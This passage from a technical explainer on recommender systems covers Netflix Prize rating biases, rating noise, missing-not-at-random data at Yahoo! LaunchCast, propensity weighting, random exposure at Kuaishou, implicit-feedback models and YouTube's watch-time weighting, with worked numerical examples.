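A person's offset also changes over time. Koren's *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2010) points out that someone who once gave three stars to films they felt neutral about may later give three stars to films they are dissatisfied with. Koren also found that the ratings a person gives on a single day tend to cluster around one value, possibly because the person is in a good mood, is judging each film against the last one, or shares the account with someone else in the household who is doing the rating.

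Koren let each film's offset vary over 30 periods of about ten weeks. He gave each user a gradual trend plus a separate adjustment for each day they rated anything, about 40 days for the average user. The table compares the resulting errors on the leaderboard ratings. The rows before Cinematch use no information about who likes which kind of film.

| Prediction | RMSE |
|---|---|
| The film's average rating | 1.0540 |
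| Mean plus fixed user and film offsets | 0.9799 |
| Film offsets also vary over time | 0.9771 |
| User offsets also drift gradually | 0.9731 |
| Separate user adjustment for each day | 0.9605 |
| User's spread of ratings also varies | 0.9555 |
| Film offset also depends on how many films the user rated that day | 0.9278 |
| Cinematch | 0.9514 |
| Winning entry | 0.8554 |

The daily adjustments help more than modelling either kind of slow drift. They help because they keep the model from treating a past good mood as a lasting preference. They can't predict a user's mood on a future day, so the model sets them to zero for new dates.

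The effect of how many films a user rated that day surprised Koren, who suggested that people who rate dozens of films at once are mostly recalling films they saw long ago. Under his theory, people who liked a popular film remember it and rate it, while those who disliked it may have forgotten it. If so, the adjustment corrects for which films people choose to rate and has little to do with changes in taste.

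The complete baseline beat Cinematch, although it did not model individual taste. A contestant could therefore make large gains by predicting how people use the rating scale. Koren cited evidence that small reductions in RMSE can noticeably improve the first few films recommended. But the same reduction can come from better predictions of either taste or use of the scale, and only better predictions of taste help much in choosing a film.

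Ratings also drifted across the whole customer base. In early 2004 the mean rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Ratings from people who had joined earlier rose too, so new customers who were easier to please don't fully explain the jump. Koren's model attributed part of the change to a steadily improving match between people and films, perhaps because Netflix's recommendations were getting better, and the rest to a sudden rise in the offsets. Koren guessed that Netflix might have changed the captions on the stars from descriptions of quality, such as "superb movie", to descriptions of feeling, such as "loved it".

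Discarding old ratings or giving them less weight to deal with drift loses information about which films appeal to the same people. Koren tried various rates of decay and got the best predictions with none at all. Modelling the drift worked better. A model with 20 factors that allowed for changes over time was more accurate than a similar one with 200 factors that did not.

### Rating the same film twice

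Even a perfect model of someone's taste would make mistakes if the person rated the same item differently each time. Hill, Stead and colleagues measured this in *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (1995), using an email service that recommended videos. At Bellcore, a telecommunications research company, they had collected about 55,000 ratings from 291 people on a scale of 1 to 10. Six weeks after the first users submitted ratings, the team asked 100 of them to rate the same list again. Of the 22 who replied, three had evidently copied their old answers. For the other 19, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.83, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly.

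The correlation of 0.83 between the two sets of ratings limits how accurately any recommender can predict them. If the noise in the two sets is independent, about 83% of the variation in ratings reflects a stable opinion and 17% is noise. A model that predicted the stable opinion perfectly would have a correlation of √0.83, or about 0.91, with the ratings. This is higher than 0.83 because the model's predictions would contain no noise, while both sets of ratings do.

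Hill and colleagues' method reached 0.62, and the ratings of two nationally known film critics reached 0.22, so noise was not yet the main obstacle. The limit is a rough estimate from 19 volunteers, who may have remembered some of their earlier answers and so appeared more consistent than they were. But the calculation also counts any real change of mind during the six weeks as noise.

Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, in *I like it... I like it not* (2009), measured the inconsistency as an RMSE, which makes it easier to compare with the Netflix Prize. The RMSE between people's repeated ratings of the same films ranged from 0.557 to 0.816, depending on the comparison. If the noise is equal and independent each time, even a perfect model would have an RMSE of about 0.39 to 0.58, which is the measured range divided by √2.

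The *magic barrier* is the lowest error that any recommender could achieve. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* reports a study that estimated it on a commercial film site. The barrier is lower for people who rate consistently. The winning Netflix entry, with an error of 0.8554, seems to be well above it. But Netflix's customers rated films over six years, sometimes from shared accounts, and were probably less consistent than volunteers in a study, so their barrier was probably higher. No recommender could therefore have removed all of the remaining error, though these studies can't show how much was unavoidable.

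Ratings from more customers would make a film's offset more precise, but Joe's opinion of *Titanic* would still usually come from a single rating.

### The pull of a displayed prediction

Netflix displayed its prediction of a customer's rating as stars beside a title, so people often saw the prediction before giving their own rating. Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, found that users tend to shift their ratings towards the prediction a system shows them, even when it is inaccurate. This is a form of *anchoring*, in which a number people have just seen influences their own estimate.

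Suppose Joe would have given a film three stars, but he sees a prediction of four and gives it 3.5, on a site that allows half stars. The model's error appears to be 0.5 instead of 1. The 3.5 then enters the training data, where it raises the film's offset and affects predictions for other people, who may rate the film higher in turn. Someone could exploit this to promote a film by submitting false ratings, which would raise the predictions and then the ratings of honest users.

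Asking people to rate the same film twice might not reveal anchoring, because seeing the same prediction both times could make their two ratings more similar. Cosley and colleagues found that users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions, which may limit deliberate abuse but does little to protect against a model that is unintentionally wrong by half a star. A site can avoid the problem by hiding its prediction until the user has rated the film, but then people can't use the prediction to decide whether to watch it.

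### From stars to thumbs

Netflix replaced the stars on its streaming service with thumbs up and thumbs down in April 2017. Stars remained on its DVD service, which had 4 million subscribers according to the Associated Press' *Netflix is looking for a thumbs-up* (2017). Netflix closed that service in 2023. According to Variety, Todd Yellin, the company's vice-president of product, told reporters that Netflix had tested thumbs with hundreds of thousands of members in 2016. Those members gave 200% more ratings.

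Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* blames confusion about what stars were for. On shopping and review sites, a rating contributes to a public average, and people rate things partly to inform others. Many members assumed that Netflix's stars worked the same way, when their main purpose was to personalise suggestions. With thumbs, members understood that they were teaching the system about their own tastes. If this is right, some of the old star ratings were meant to inform other people, and a model that treated them as statements of personal preference mislabelled them.

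Another reason Yellin gave was that members would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, yet watch the silly films more often. Netflix had once relied entirely on stars and had collected more than 10 billion of them, but it came to consider behaviour more important. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) also reported his remarks about the gap between ratings and viewing.

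The ratings could have been accurate despite this gap, because a person can admire a documentary and still want something lighter after work. They may also watch a comedy several times and a documentary only once without valuing the comedy more. Netflix wanted to know what people would choose next, but the stars recorded what they thought of a film. How well viewing predicts those choices is a separate question.

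Thumbs are also stated opinions, so the gap between what members say they like and what they watch remains, though it is harder to see. A member who would have given the documentary five stars and the comedy three might well give both a thumbs up, and the label would no longer rank the documentary first. Netflix lost a distinction that had predicted viewing poorly, along with whatever it revealed about which films people loved.

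A thumbs down is also an instruction to hide the title. Netflix promised to stop suggesting it and remove it from the member's homepage, though the member could still search for it. If a model trained on thumbs is wrong about the member's taste, later data is therefore unlikely to correct the error, because Netflix no longer recommends the title to them.

### What a two-point scale loses

YouTube had already found that its users rarely used the middle of a five-star scale. In September 2009 it published a chart of its ratings, and YouTube's *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* reported that the overwhelming majority of videos had five stars. The AppsLab's *What's the Best Way to Collect Ratings?* (2009), which described the chart as a count of ratings rather than videos, reported that one star was a very distant second, with almost nothing in between. YouTube concluded that people were using the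 stars as a seal of approval, asked whether thumbs would work better, and switched to them in 2010.

Netflix had more to lose, because a mean of about 3.6 is too low for a service where nearly everyone gives five stars. One way to estimate the loss is to count *bits*. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a scale with several answers, the average information in a rating is the sum, over the possible answers, of

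share of ratings × log₂(1 / share of ratings)

If 90% of ratings are five stars and 10% are one star, a rating contains about 0.47 bits of information. A thumb would contain the same amount, so a site with that pattern would lose none of it by switching to thumbs.

Suppose instead that 5% of ratings are one star, 10% are two, 30% are three, 35% are four and 20% are five, for a mean of 3.55. Each star rating then contains about 2.06 bits. If people give a thumbs up to everything they would have rated four or five, 55% of thumbs are up and each contains about 0.99 bits. Three thumbs then provide 2.98 bits, more than the single star rating they replace. But if people also give a thumbs up to three-star films, 85% of thumbs are up, each contains only 0.61 bits, and three provide 1.83, less than the star rating. Tripling the number of ratings could therefore increase or reduce the total information,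 depending on which films members give a thumbs up.

The calculation is crude because it counts noise as information. If a viewer wavers between three stars and four, the difference adds to the total but reveals nothing about their taste. The calculation also doesn't account for who gives the extra ratings. A first thumb from someone who had never rated anything may improve that person's suggestions more than a fiftieth star rating improves an enthusiast's.

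The time a rating takes also matters. *Rating: How Difficult is It?* (2011) describes a survey in which 348 people rated films and product reviews with a like button, thumbs, five stars and a 100-point slider, to compare the effort each scale requires. Ratings on coarse scales take less time, but each one has less predictive value. Researchers have proposed comparing scales by the bits of preference information they yield per second, after allowing for noise. The rise in ratings that Netflix reported does not show which scale is better by this measure, and Netflix's announcement did not include any measure of whether recommendations had improved.

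Models trained on thumbs still need user offsets, because a generous member may give a thumbs up to anything watchable, while a strict one saves it for favourites. The model can add the offsets to the score before converting it into a probability, and train on the logarithmic loss for yes-or-no labels instead of squared error. If a member approves of nearly everything, another thumbs up will barely change the model, but a thumbs down will change it a good deal.

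Netflix said it would keep using members' existing star ratings. Anyone who converts those ratings to thumbs has to decide whether three stars counts as approval. In the example above, 85% of the old ratings would be positive if it does, and 55% if it counts as disapproval. An engineer could avoid a cutoff by training one model to predict both stars and thumbs from the same underlying factors, with a separate loss for each.

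In April 2022 Netflix added a double thumbs up, which lets members distinguish titles they love from those they only like. This restores some of the detail at the upper end of the scale, but disapproval still has only one level.

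## Missing ratings at Yahoo! Music

Koren's models for the Netflix Prize learned only from the ratings customers gave. This works well if the missing ratings would have been similar. But people choose what to watch or listen to, and then whether to rate it, and both choices depend on their tastes. A listener who has never rated any of a band's songs may have avoided them because she expected to dislike them.

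Ratings are *missing at random* if, given the ratings on record, the chance that a rating is missing does not depend on what it would have been. Otherwise, they are *missing not at random*. Ratings can be missing at random even if jazz fans rate more jazz songs than other people do. But among listeners with the same recorded ratings, those who would love a song must be no more likely to rate it than those who would hate it.

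Suppose that 200 of 1,000 listeners would give a song five stars and the other 800 would give it one, so the mean is 1.8. If a random tenth of each group rates it, the data contain 20 fives and 80 ones, and the mean is still 1.8. But listeners mostly rate songs they chose and like. If half of the first group and only 5% of the second rate it, the data contain 100 fives and 40 ones, and the mean is about 3.9.

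The usual test would not reveal the error, because the ratings held back for it come from the same volunteers. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, give an extreme case in which people rate only the songs they would give five stars. A model trained on these ratings predicts five stars for everything and gets a perfect test score, even if people would give every unrated song one star.

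### Ten songs chosen at random

To find out what the missing ratings look like, researchers have to get people to rate things they did not choose. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues did this in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2007) with users of LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service. LaunchCast used listeners' ratings to decide what to play them. They recruited 35,786 people through a link in the player between 22 August and 12 September 2006. Each person rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, and could listen to a 30-second clip of each. The main analysis compared these ratings with the ones that 5,400 of the participants had already volunteered for songs in the same set.

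Four-star and five-star ratings were many times rarer among ratings of random songs than among volunteered ratings. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms, 2024) describes both distributions for 2,361 of the more active listeners. One star was the most common volunteered rating, followed by five stars. For random songs, ratings became steadily less common from one star up to five.

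The difference between the distributions seems to come mostly from which songs people rated, rather than from people judging a song more harshly when they hear a short clip in a survey. In about 1,700 cases a participant had rated the same song both in the survey and in ordinary use, and the two ratings agreed well.

The participants also answered questions about their rating habits, and 65% said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Marlin and colleagues later attributed this to the design of LaunchCast, where listeners could control what came next only by rating songs. This gave them good reason to rate songs they wanted to hear again or avoid, but little reason to rate others. The pattern of missing ratings could differ on a service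 with different controls.

Marlin and colleagues also used data from 400 of the participants to estimate how likely a rating was to have been recorded. The chance was 1.4% for a song the listener would give one star, 1.1% for two stars, 2.7% for three, 6.3% for four and 22.5% for five. This seems to conflict with the survey, in which most people said they very often rated songs they hated. The results probably differ because the survey asked about songs people had heard, while the estimates cover all 1,000 songs. The station tried to play songs people liked, so they seldom heard ones they would have hated.

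### Learning from unrated songs

Marlin and colleagues then built these chances into a model. The basic model sorts listeners into groups with similar tastes and estimates, for each group and song, the probability of each number of stars. The extended version adds a second step, in which a rating of *v* stars is recorded with probability μ*ᵥ*. Training fits the model to both the recorded and the missing ratings.

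The model might start by giving a listener a 50% chance of rating a song one star and a 50% chance of rating it five. If the listener has not rated the song, the model multiplies each chance by the probability that a song with that star value goes unrated, which is 0.986 for one star and 0.775 for five. After rescaling so that the two chances add up to 100%, the chance of five stars falls to 44%. One unrated song is weak evidence, but listeners in the training data left an average of about 978 of the 1,000 songs unrated.

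The researchers trained both versions on volunteered ratings and tested them on the random songs. The basic model was off by 1.21 stars on average and the extended one by 0.71. Sorting listeners into more groups helped the basic model fit the volunteered ratings but made its predictions for the random songs slightly worse.

That improvement depended on having some random ratings to estimate the μ values. When the extended model learned these values during training, it still beat the basic one, but by much less, even with the earlier estimates as a guide. It tended to converge on a solution in which nearly all the missing ratings were two stars. More than one explanation of the missing ratings may fit the volunteered ratings alone. Marlin pointed out in his 2008 doctoral thesis that a wrong model of the missing data also biases the results.

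*Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) repeated the comparison with more methods, including matrix factorization. Models that accounted for missing ratings were again the best at both predicting stars and ranking on random songs, but the basic model predicted ratings significantly better on songs the listeners had chosen. Marlin and Zemel consider random songs the more relevant test, because a recommender has to judge songs the listener has not rated. This is a good argument, but a recommender mostly needs to find the few songs a person will love, and most of the random songs got low ratings. Marlin and colleagues acknowledged that their ranking test might therefore mainly measure how well a model distinguishes bad songs from worse ones.

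### Ratings as treatments

In a medical study, researchers see a drug's effect only in the patients who took it. If doctors gave it to the patients they expected to benefit most, the average result overstates the drug's benefit. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, argue that recommenders have the same problem. Showing someone a film is like giving a treatment, and the rating is the outcome. Engineers know the probability of each treatment if their system assigns it, but they have to estimate it if users choose films for themselves.

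The propensity here is the probability that a particular person's rating of a particular item is on record. Schnabel and colleagues estimate a model's average error as

(1 / (number of users × number of items)) × sum over recorded ratings of (error on the rating / propensity of the rating)

The division corrects for uneven recording as it does for clicks. Schnabel and colleagues illustrate the problem with horror fans and romance fans. In a simplified version with invented numbers, there are 100 fans of each kind and two films, one horror and one romance. Everyone would give their own kind of film five stars and the other kind one star, so the 400 possible ratings are 200 fives and 200 ones. People rate half of the films they like and 5% of those they dislike, which leaves 100 fives and 10 ones on record.

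Model A predicts five stars for every film. Model B predicts four stars for films people like and two for films they dislike. A's true average error is 2 stars, because it is right on half the ratings and off by 4 on the rest, while B is always off by 1. On the recorded ratings, A's average error is only 40/110, or about 0.36, so it looks much better than B. With weighting, each recorded five-star rating counts as 1/0.5 = 2 ratings and each recorded one-star rating as 1/0.05 = 20. A's estimated error becomes (100 × 0 × 2 + 10 × 4 × 20) / 400 = 2 and B's becomes (100 × 1 × 2 + 10 × 1 × 20) / 400 = 1, which match their true errors.

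Schnabel and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in a simulation based on 100,000 real film ratings. They used a model to fill in the missing ratings, so that they knew every rating, then revealed about 5% of them, favouring high ones. One set of predictions changed some one-star ratings to five stars and had a true average error of 0.102. Another changed some four-star ratings to five stars and had a true average error of 0.026. The unweighted estimates of these errors were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions appear more accurate. The weighted estimates matched the true errors.

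Schnabel and colleagues trained an ordinary matrix factorization model with user and item offsets, but divided each rating's squared error by its propensity. They tested it on the Yahoo! data and on a new dataset in which 290 online workers looked for a coat in a simulated shop, then rated 24 coats they had explored and 16 random ones. On the random items, the weighted model had a lower mean squared error than the unweighted one, at 0.989 versus 1.891 for songs and 1.093 versus 1.202 for coats.

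The much larger gain for songs came with propensities estimated partly from random ratings. Schnabel and colleagues set aside 5% of the random-song ratings and used the formula

propensity of a rating of *r* stars = (share of *r* among volunteered ratings × share of all possible ratings on record) / (share of *r* among random ratings)

If 2% of possible ratings are recorded, and five-star ratings make up 40% of volunteered ratings but 5% of random ones, the propensity of a five-star rating is 0.40 × 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.16. For the coats, the researchers predicted propensities from facts about the shoppers and coats, such as age group and whether the shop had promoted the coat. This method needs no random ratings, but it assumes that those facts capture everything relevant.

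### When weighting fails

As with clicks, weighting can't correct for ratings that had no chance of being recorded. If horror fans never rated romance films and romance fans never rated horror, the record in the example would contain only fives, and model A would seem perfect however the fives were weighted.

Poor estimates of the propensities also cause errors. If an engineer thinks people rate 10% of the films they dislike, when the true figure is 5%, each one-star rating counts 10 times instead of 20, and A's estimated error falls from 2 to 1. In the simulations by Schnabel and colleagues, weighting still worked better than no weighting when the propensity estimates were poor. But the chance of a rating in those simulations depended only on its number of stars, as their formula assumes, so they did not test what happens when something else affects which films people rate.

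That can easily happen. If a friend recommends a song, a listener may be more likely to play it, rate it and enjoy it. A service that doesn't know about the recommendation will give the same propensity to listeners who received it and those who didn't, so the weighted ratings will still be too high. *PUID* (2026) describes this problem, called *hidden confounding*, as widespread in recommendation.

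A popular extension of weighting, the *doubly robust* estimator, fills in a predicted error for every missing rating and then uses the weighted recorded ratings to correct those predictions. It is accurate on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right, but a hidden cause can make both wrong. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes two other ways to handle hidden causes. One is to assume a limit on how far off the propensities could be and train the model for the worst case within it, but someone has to choose that limit. The other is to add data that hidden causes did not affect, such as ratings of randomly chosen items.

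*ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several corrections on the Yahoo! songs, the coats and a log from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, and its results support using random data. The table gives the scores on random items. A score is the chance that a model ranks something a user liked above something the same user did not like, so guessing would get 0.5. The last three methods train partly on random data.

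| Method | Coats | Yahoo! songs | Kuaishou videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matrix factorization | 0.665 | 0.646 | 0.562 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.674 | 0.644 | 0.542 |
| Doubly robust | 0.684 | 0.645 | 0.466 |
| AutoDebias | 0.664 | 0.668 | 0.596 |
| InterD | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.625 |
| ConAlign | 0.686 | 0.684 | 0.637 |

Propensity weighting did not help on the Yahoo! songs, although Schnabel and colleagues had found that it nearly halved the squared error there. The results may differ because the two teams measured different things. Volunteered ratings are much higher than ratings of randomly chosen songs, so a correction that lowers every prediction can greatly reduce the error in stars without changing which songs come first. ConAlign's developers ran the comparison and may have tuned their own method more carefully than its rivals, but the other two methods that use random data also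 beat weighting on both the songs and the videos.

### How recommenders shape their own data

Because LaunchCast listeners' ratings influenced what the station played next, each round of training data depended on what the model had learned from the last one. Suppose a listener would enjoy 70% of folk songs and 60% of jazz songs, but after a few early ratings the model's estimates are 50% for folk and 60% for jazz. If the station now plays only jazz, the jazz estimate becomes very precise while the folk estimate stays wrong. Weighting can't fix this, because the probability that the listener rates a folk song is now zero.

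If the station instead plays a folk song one time in twenty, the listener will hear about 50 in the next 1,000 songs and enjoy about 35 of them. That is enough to show that the listener enjoys more than 50% of folk songs, though the estimate could easily be off by six or seven percentage points. With random exposure, engineers also know the chance of showing each item, because they set it themselves.

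Kuaishou did this on a large scale in 2022, occasionally replacing a video in a user's feed with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the random videos with the rest of the feed, using the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos in both. People watched 34% of a video's length on average when the recommender had chosen it, but 13% when it appeared at random. Data on recommended videos alone would therefore greatly overestimate how much of a video a typical user would watch. Those data were better for comparing categories, since seven of the ten most-watched categories were the same in both sets.

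Zhang, Lu and colleagues also used the random videos to correct later data. They measured the gap between ordinary and random viewing for each category over nine days, then used those gaps to adjust the ordinary figures for the next eight days. This cut the average error from 18.5 percentage points to 2.5. It is unknown whether the adjustment would still work after months.

Random videos show people more things they don't want. At the viewing rates above, giving them 1% of places in the feed would reduce the average share watched by about 0.6%. Kuaishou now inserts random videos permanently but keeps them to a negligible fraction of the feed. In a live test on 10% of users, ConAlign, which trains on these videos, increased daily active users by 0.069% and had no clear effect on total viewing time. The gain is small, but the ConAlign team notes that such figures are hard to improve on a mature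 service.

Shuffling the whole list can make the service significantly worse for users. *ACT* (2025) describes a milder method, which shows two random candidates in prominent positions on a small fraction of requests. But the candidates come from a pool the system has already selected, so the method provides no information about items outside that pool.

Keeping random exposure rare also limits the precision of the results, even when engineers know every propensity. In one simulation by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the recommender seldom showed some kinds of video to some users, so a few views got very large weights. The 60,000 weighted views were about as informative as 3,200 equally weighted ones. A simple adjustment for each user's average was biased but still more accurate than weighting by the true propensities.

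Showing people random items also doesn't make them rate those items. Participants in the LaunchCast study were asked to rate all ten songs, but someone who comes across a random video in a feed can ignore the rating buttons, as most people do. Ratings are therefore still missing not at random, because people with strong opinions are more likely to give them. Kuaishou's experiment largely avoids this problem by recording watch time, which is available for every video shown.

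## Viewing time as a label in television and at YouTube

A television set-top box records which channel it is tuned to and when. A company can tell from this log that a household watched 70% of one programme and every episode of another, but the log contains no ratings or dislikes. Koren's Netflix models could ignore missing ratings because customers had given both low and high ratings. A model that ignored unwatched programmes would have only positive examples, and could fit them perfectly by predicting that everyone likes everything. Engineers therefore have to decide how to interpret unwatched programmes.

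### Preference and confidence

Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a recommender for a digital television service. They argued against treating the amount of viewing as a rating, because someone may watch a favourite film once and tune in every week to a series they only quite like. But repeated viewing makes it less likely that the household had the show on by accident.

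They therefore turned each household's viewing of a show into two numbers. If *r* is the number of times the household watched it, counting 70% of a show as 0.7, then

- the *preference* *p* is 1 if *r* is above zero, and 0 otherwise
- the *confidence* *c* is 1 + α × *r*, where a value of 40 for α worked well

An unwatched show gets a preference of 0 with a confidence of only 1, since the household may not have known about it or may have been watching something else. One full viewing gives a preference of 1 with a confidence of 41. The model is matrix factorization, as at Netflix, and training minimises

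sum over all households and shows of *c* × (*p* − prediction)² + λ × (sum of all squared factors)

If the model predicts 0.6 for a show that the household watched once, the loss is 41 × 0.4², or 6.56. The same prediction for an unwatched show gives a loss of 1 × 0.6², or 0.36. To recommend anything new, the model must give some unwatched shows fairly high scores, and it can do so because those scores add little to the loss.

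The data came from about 300,000 set-top boxes and 17,000 shows over four weeks. Of the roughly 5 billion pairs of a box and a show, 32 million had any viewing. To avoid going through the empty pairs one by one, Hu and colleagues alternated between solving for the households' factors with the shows' factors fixed and doing the reverse. Because every unwatched show has the same confidence, they could compute one total over all shows, use it for every household, and adjust it for the few shows that household watched. The running time therefore grows with the amount of viewing rather than with the number of pairs.

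They also had to deal with televisions that people leave on. Their rule multiplies *r* by a weight that falls with each successive show after the viewer changes channel. The weight is 50% for the third show, about 12% for the fourth and about 2% for the fifth.

To test the model, they ranked all the shows for each household and checked where in the ranking the shows that household watched the following week appeared. They left out viewings of less than half a show, and shows the household had already watched in the first four weeks, because those are easy to predict. The table gives the average position as a percentage of the list, weighted by viewing, so lower is better and random guessing would score 50%. The factor models in the table have 100 factors.

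| Method | Average position |
|---|---|
| Most popular shows first | 16.46% |
| Factors fitted to the amount of viewing | 13.40% |
| Shows similar to those already watched | 10.74% |
| Factors fitted to preference alone | 10.49% |
| Factors fitted to preference, weighted by confidence | 8.56% |

Treating viewing as a rating did worse than looking for similar shows, and adding confidence improved the results about as much as most changes of method in the table. Most of that improvement probably came from giving watched shows far more weight than unwatched ones, and the amount of viewing may have mattered little. Video recorders left running had produced values of *r* in the hundreds, so in this test Hu and colleagues replaced *r* in the confidence formula with log(1 + *r* / 0.00000001). With that formula, watching 1% of a show gives about three-quarters as much confidence as watching all of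 it, and a hundred full viewings give a quarter more than one.

More data on a household also did little to improve accuracy. The model was about equally accurate for light and heavy viewers, except in households with almost no history, perhaps because several people share the most-used televisions. Hu and colleagues also acknowledged that a model can score well on their test by predicting what people will watch anyway, while a recommender is meant to find programmes they would otherwise have missed.

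### Pairing what people chose with what they did not

Most of the shows that a recommender has to rank are labelled 0 in the training data. A model flexible enough to fit those labels exactly would predict 0 for all of these shows and couldn't rank them. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2009) pointed out that such models work only because the penalty on large factors stops them from fitting the data so closely. Their alternative, *Bayesian Personalized Ranking* (BPR), uses pairwise preferences. It assumes that a user prefers each item they consumed to each item they did not, and assumes nothing about the order of two items they consumed or two they did not.

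For each pair, the loss is

−ln σ(score of the consumed item − score of the other item)

where σ is the usual formula for turning a score into a probability. This is the pairwise loss common in reward models, added up over all pairs, with a penalty on large factors.

Suppose a user has factors (0.5, 1.0), a film she watched has (0.4, 0.2) and a film she did not watch has (0.8, 0.3). The films score 0.4 and 0.7, so the difference is −0.3. BPR assumes that she prefers the film she watched. The model gives that preference a probability of 43%, so the loss is 0.85.

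Training changes every factor in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong order, here 57%. With a step size of 0.1, and leaving out the penalty, the multiplier is 0.057. The update has three parts:

- The watched film moves towards the user's factors, by 0.057 × (0.5, 1.0), to about (0.43, 0.26).
- The unwatched film moves away by the same amount, to about (0.77, 0.24).
- The user moves by 0.057 times the watched film's old factors minus the unwatched film's, to about (0.48, 0.99).

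The scores are now about 0.46 and 0.61, and the probability of the assumed preference has risen to 46%. If the watched film had already scored 3 points higher, the multiplier would have been only 0.005. Training therefore changes the scores most for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

As with the user offsets at Netflix, a person's general level of activity cancels out within a pair. If the model added 2 to all her scores because she watches a lot, the films would start at 2.4 and 2.7, and the difference would still be −0.3. But her activity still affects how much she influences training. In a catalogue of 4,000 items, someone who bought 100 of them provides 390,000 pairs, while someone who bought 10 provides 39,900. BPR draws at random from everyone's pairs, so it draws the heavier buyer's nearly ten times as often.

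Rendle and colleagues tested BPR on 426,612 purchases by 10,000 customers of an online shop, and on a sample of Netflix ratings with the stars removed. They hid one item from each user's history and measured how often the model scored it above items the user had not chosen. BPR beat the other ways of training on both datasets. On the Netflix sample, a BPR model with 8 factors did about as well as a confidence-weighted model with 128. The Netflix data had no viewing amounts for setting the confidence, so the comparison tested only part of what Hu and colleagues had proposed.

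With the stars removed, the Netflix task was to predict which films people would rate, so a film that a customer had given one star counted as better than every film they had not rated. In that case the error is in the chosen item, but errors in the unchosen item of a pair are probably more common. Rendle and colleagues describe the unchosen items as a mixture of things the user doesn't want and things they may want later. An item that the user would like but has not yet chosen is a *false negative*, and BPR trains the model to score it lower than the items they chose.

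The shop's customers had each bought about 43 of its 4,000 items. If a customer would have been happy with another 200, about one in twenty of the losing items drawn at random for that customer would be a false negative. Some of these errors average out, because other customers did buy the item and their pairs raise its score. They don't average out for a new or obscure item, which is nearly always on the losing side, whatever its quality, because few people have come across it. The test has the same flaw, since it also counts every unchosen item as worse than the hidden one. Joachims's rule for search results produces fewer false negatives because it counts a result as losing only if the searcher had probably seen it and passed over it.

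### Weighting clicks by minutes at YouTube

YouTube usually knows which videos it showed, so it has more reason than a television company to treat an ignored video as a negative example. It also knows how long people watched. In 2012 YouTube said it had changed its search and suggestions to favour videos that people watch rather than ones they only click on. A misleading title or thumbnail can attract many clicks from people who leave after a few seconds.

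Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, describe a system with two stages, in which one neural network picks out candidate videos and another ranks them. The ranking network trains on a yes-or-no label for whether the user clicked, but each click counts in proportion to the time the user then spent watching. If *p* is the predicted probability, the loss is

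- −*T* × ln *p* for a video that the user clicked and watched for time *T*
- −ln(1 − *p*) for a video that the user ignored

To see what the model learns, consider *N* similar occasions on which YouTube showed a video, with *k* clicks. The total loss is −(total watch time) × ln *p* − (*N* − *k*) × ln(1 − *p*). It is lowest when

*p* / (1 − *p*) = total watch time / (*N* − *k*)

The left-hand side is the *odds*. The expected watch time per showing is the total watch time divided by *N*. When clicks are rare, *N* − *k* is close to *N*, so the odds are close to the expected watch time. With the usual formula for turning a score *s* into a probability, the odds equal e^*s*, so YouTube can compute them directly from the score when it ranks videos.

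Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and gets 20 clicks, each followed by 5 minutes of viewing. The 100 minutes of viewing give odds of 100 / 980, or 0.102, close to the true average of 0.100 minutes per showing. A second video, also shown 1,000 times, gets 50 clicks, each followed by 1 minute of viewing, so its odds are 50 / 950, or 0.053. The first video ranks higher although it gets fewer than half as many clicks.

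The approximation fails when clicks are common. If half of those 1,000 people had clicked and watched for 5 minutes, the odds would be 2,500 / 500 = 5, twice the true average of 2.5. This matters on apps such as Kuaishou, which plays videos full-screen one after another, so there are no ignored thumbnails to serve as negatives. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) adapted YouTube's method to Kuaishou by counting the longest 40% of viewings as positive. On a log of 1.35 billion viewings, the adapted method ordered each user's videos slightly better than ordinary regression on watch time, but its average error in predicting watch time was more than twice as large, as one would expect from odds when positives are so common.

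### Long videos and long viewings

Weighting by time also favours long videos. Someone who gives up on a five-minute video after one minute counts for twice as much as someone who watches all of a 30-second video. Zhan and colleagues found that viewing time on Kuaishou rose with the length of the video, and that the app increasingly showed people longer videos over 11 months. The longer videos then supplied more of the training data, which could strengthen the tendency.

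To correct this, Zhan and colleagues grouped videos by length and replaced each viewing time with its percentile within its group. A one-minute viewing of a five-minute video gets the label 0.4 if it is longer than 40% of the viewings in its group, while a complete viewing of the 30-second video might get 0.8. The model learns to predict these percentiles by minimising squared error. To rank videos, it converts each prediction back into seconds, using the viewing times in that video's group.

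When two videos suit a viewer equally well, the longer one can therefore still rank first. Zhan and colleagues consider this legitimate because people do spend longer on longer videos. They wanted to stop long viewings from dominating the training and a video's length from influencing how often the app shows it. About 30 groups worked best, because with many more, each group had too few viewings for reliable percentiles.

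In a 24-hour live test, Kuaishou gave each method to 5% of its users, or more than 15 million people. Compared with ordinary regression, YouTube's weighting raised total watch time by 0.184% and the percentile method raised it by 0.746%. Zhan and colleagues put the usual gain from a new algorithm at about 0.1%. But likes rose by about 1% under YouTube's weighting and did not change significantly under the percentile method. One day is too short to show whether the drift towards long videos would stop.

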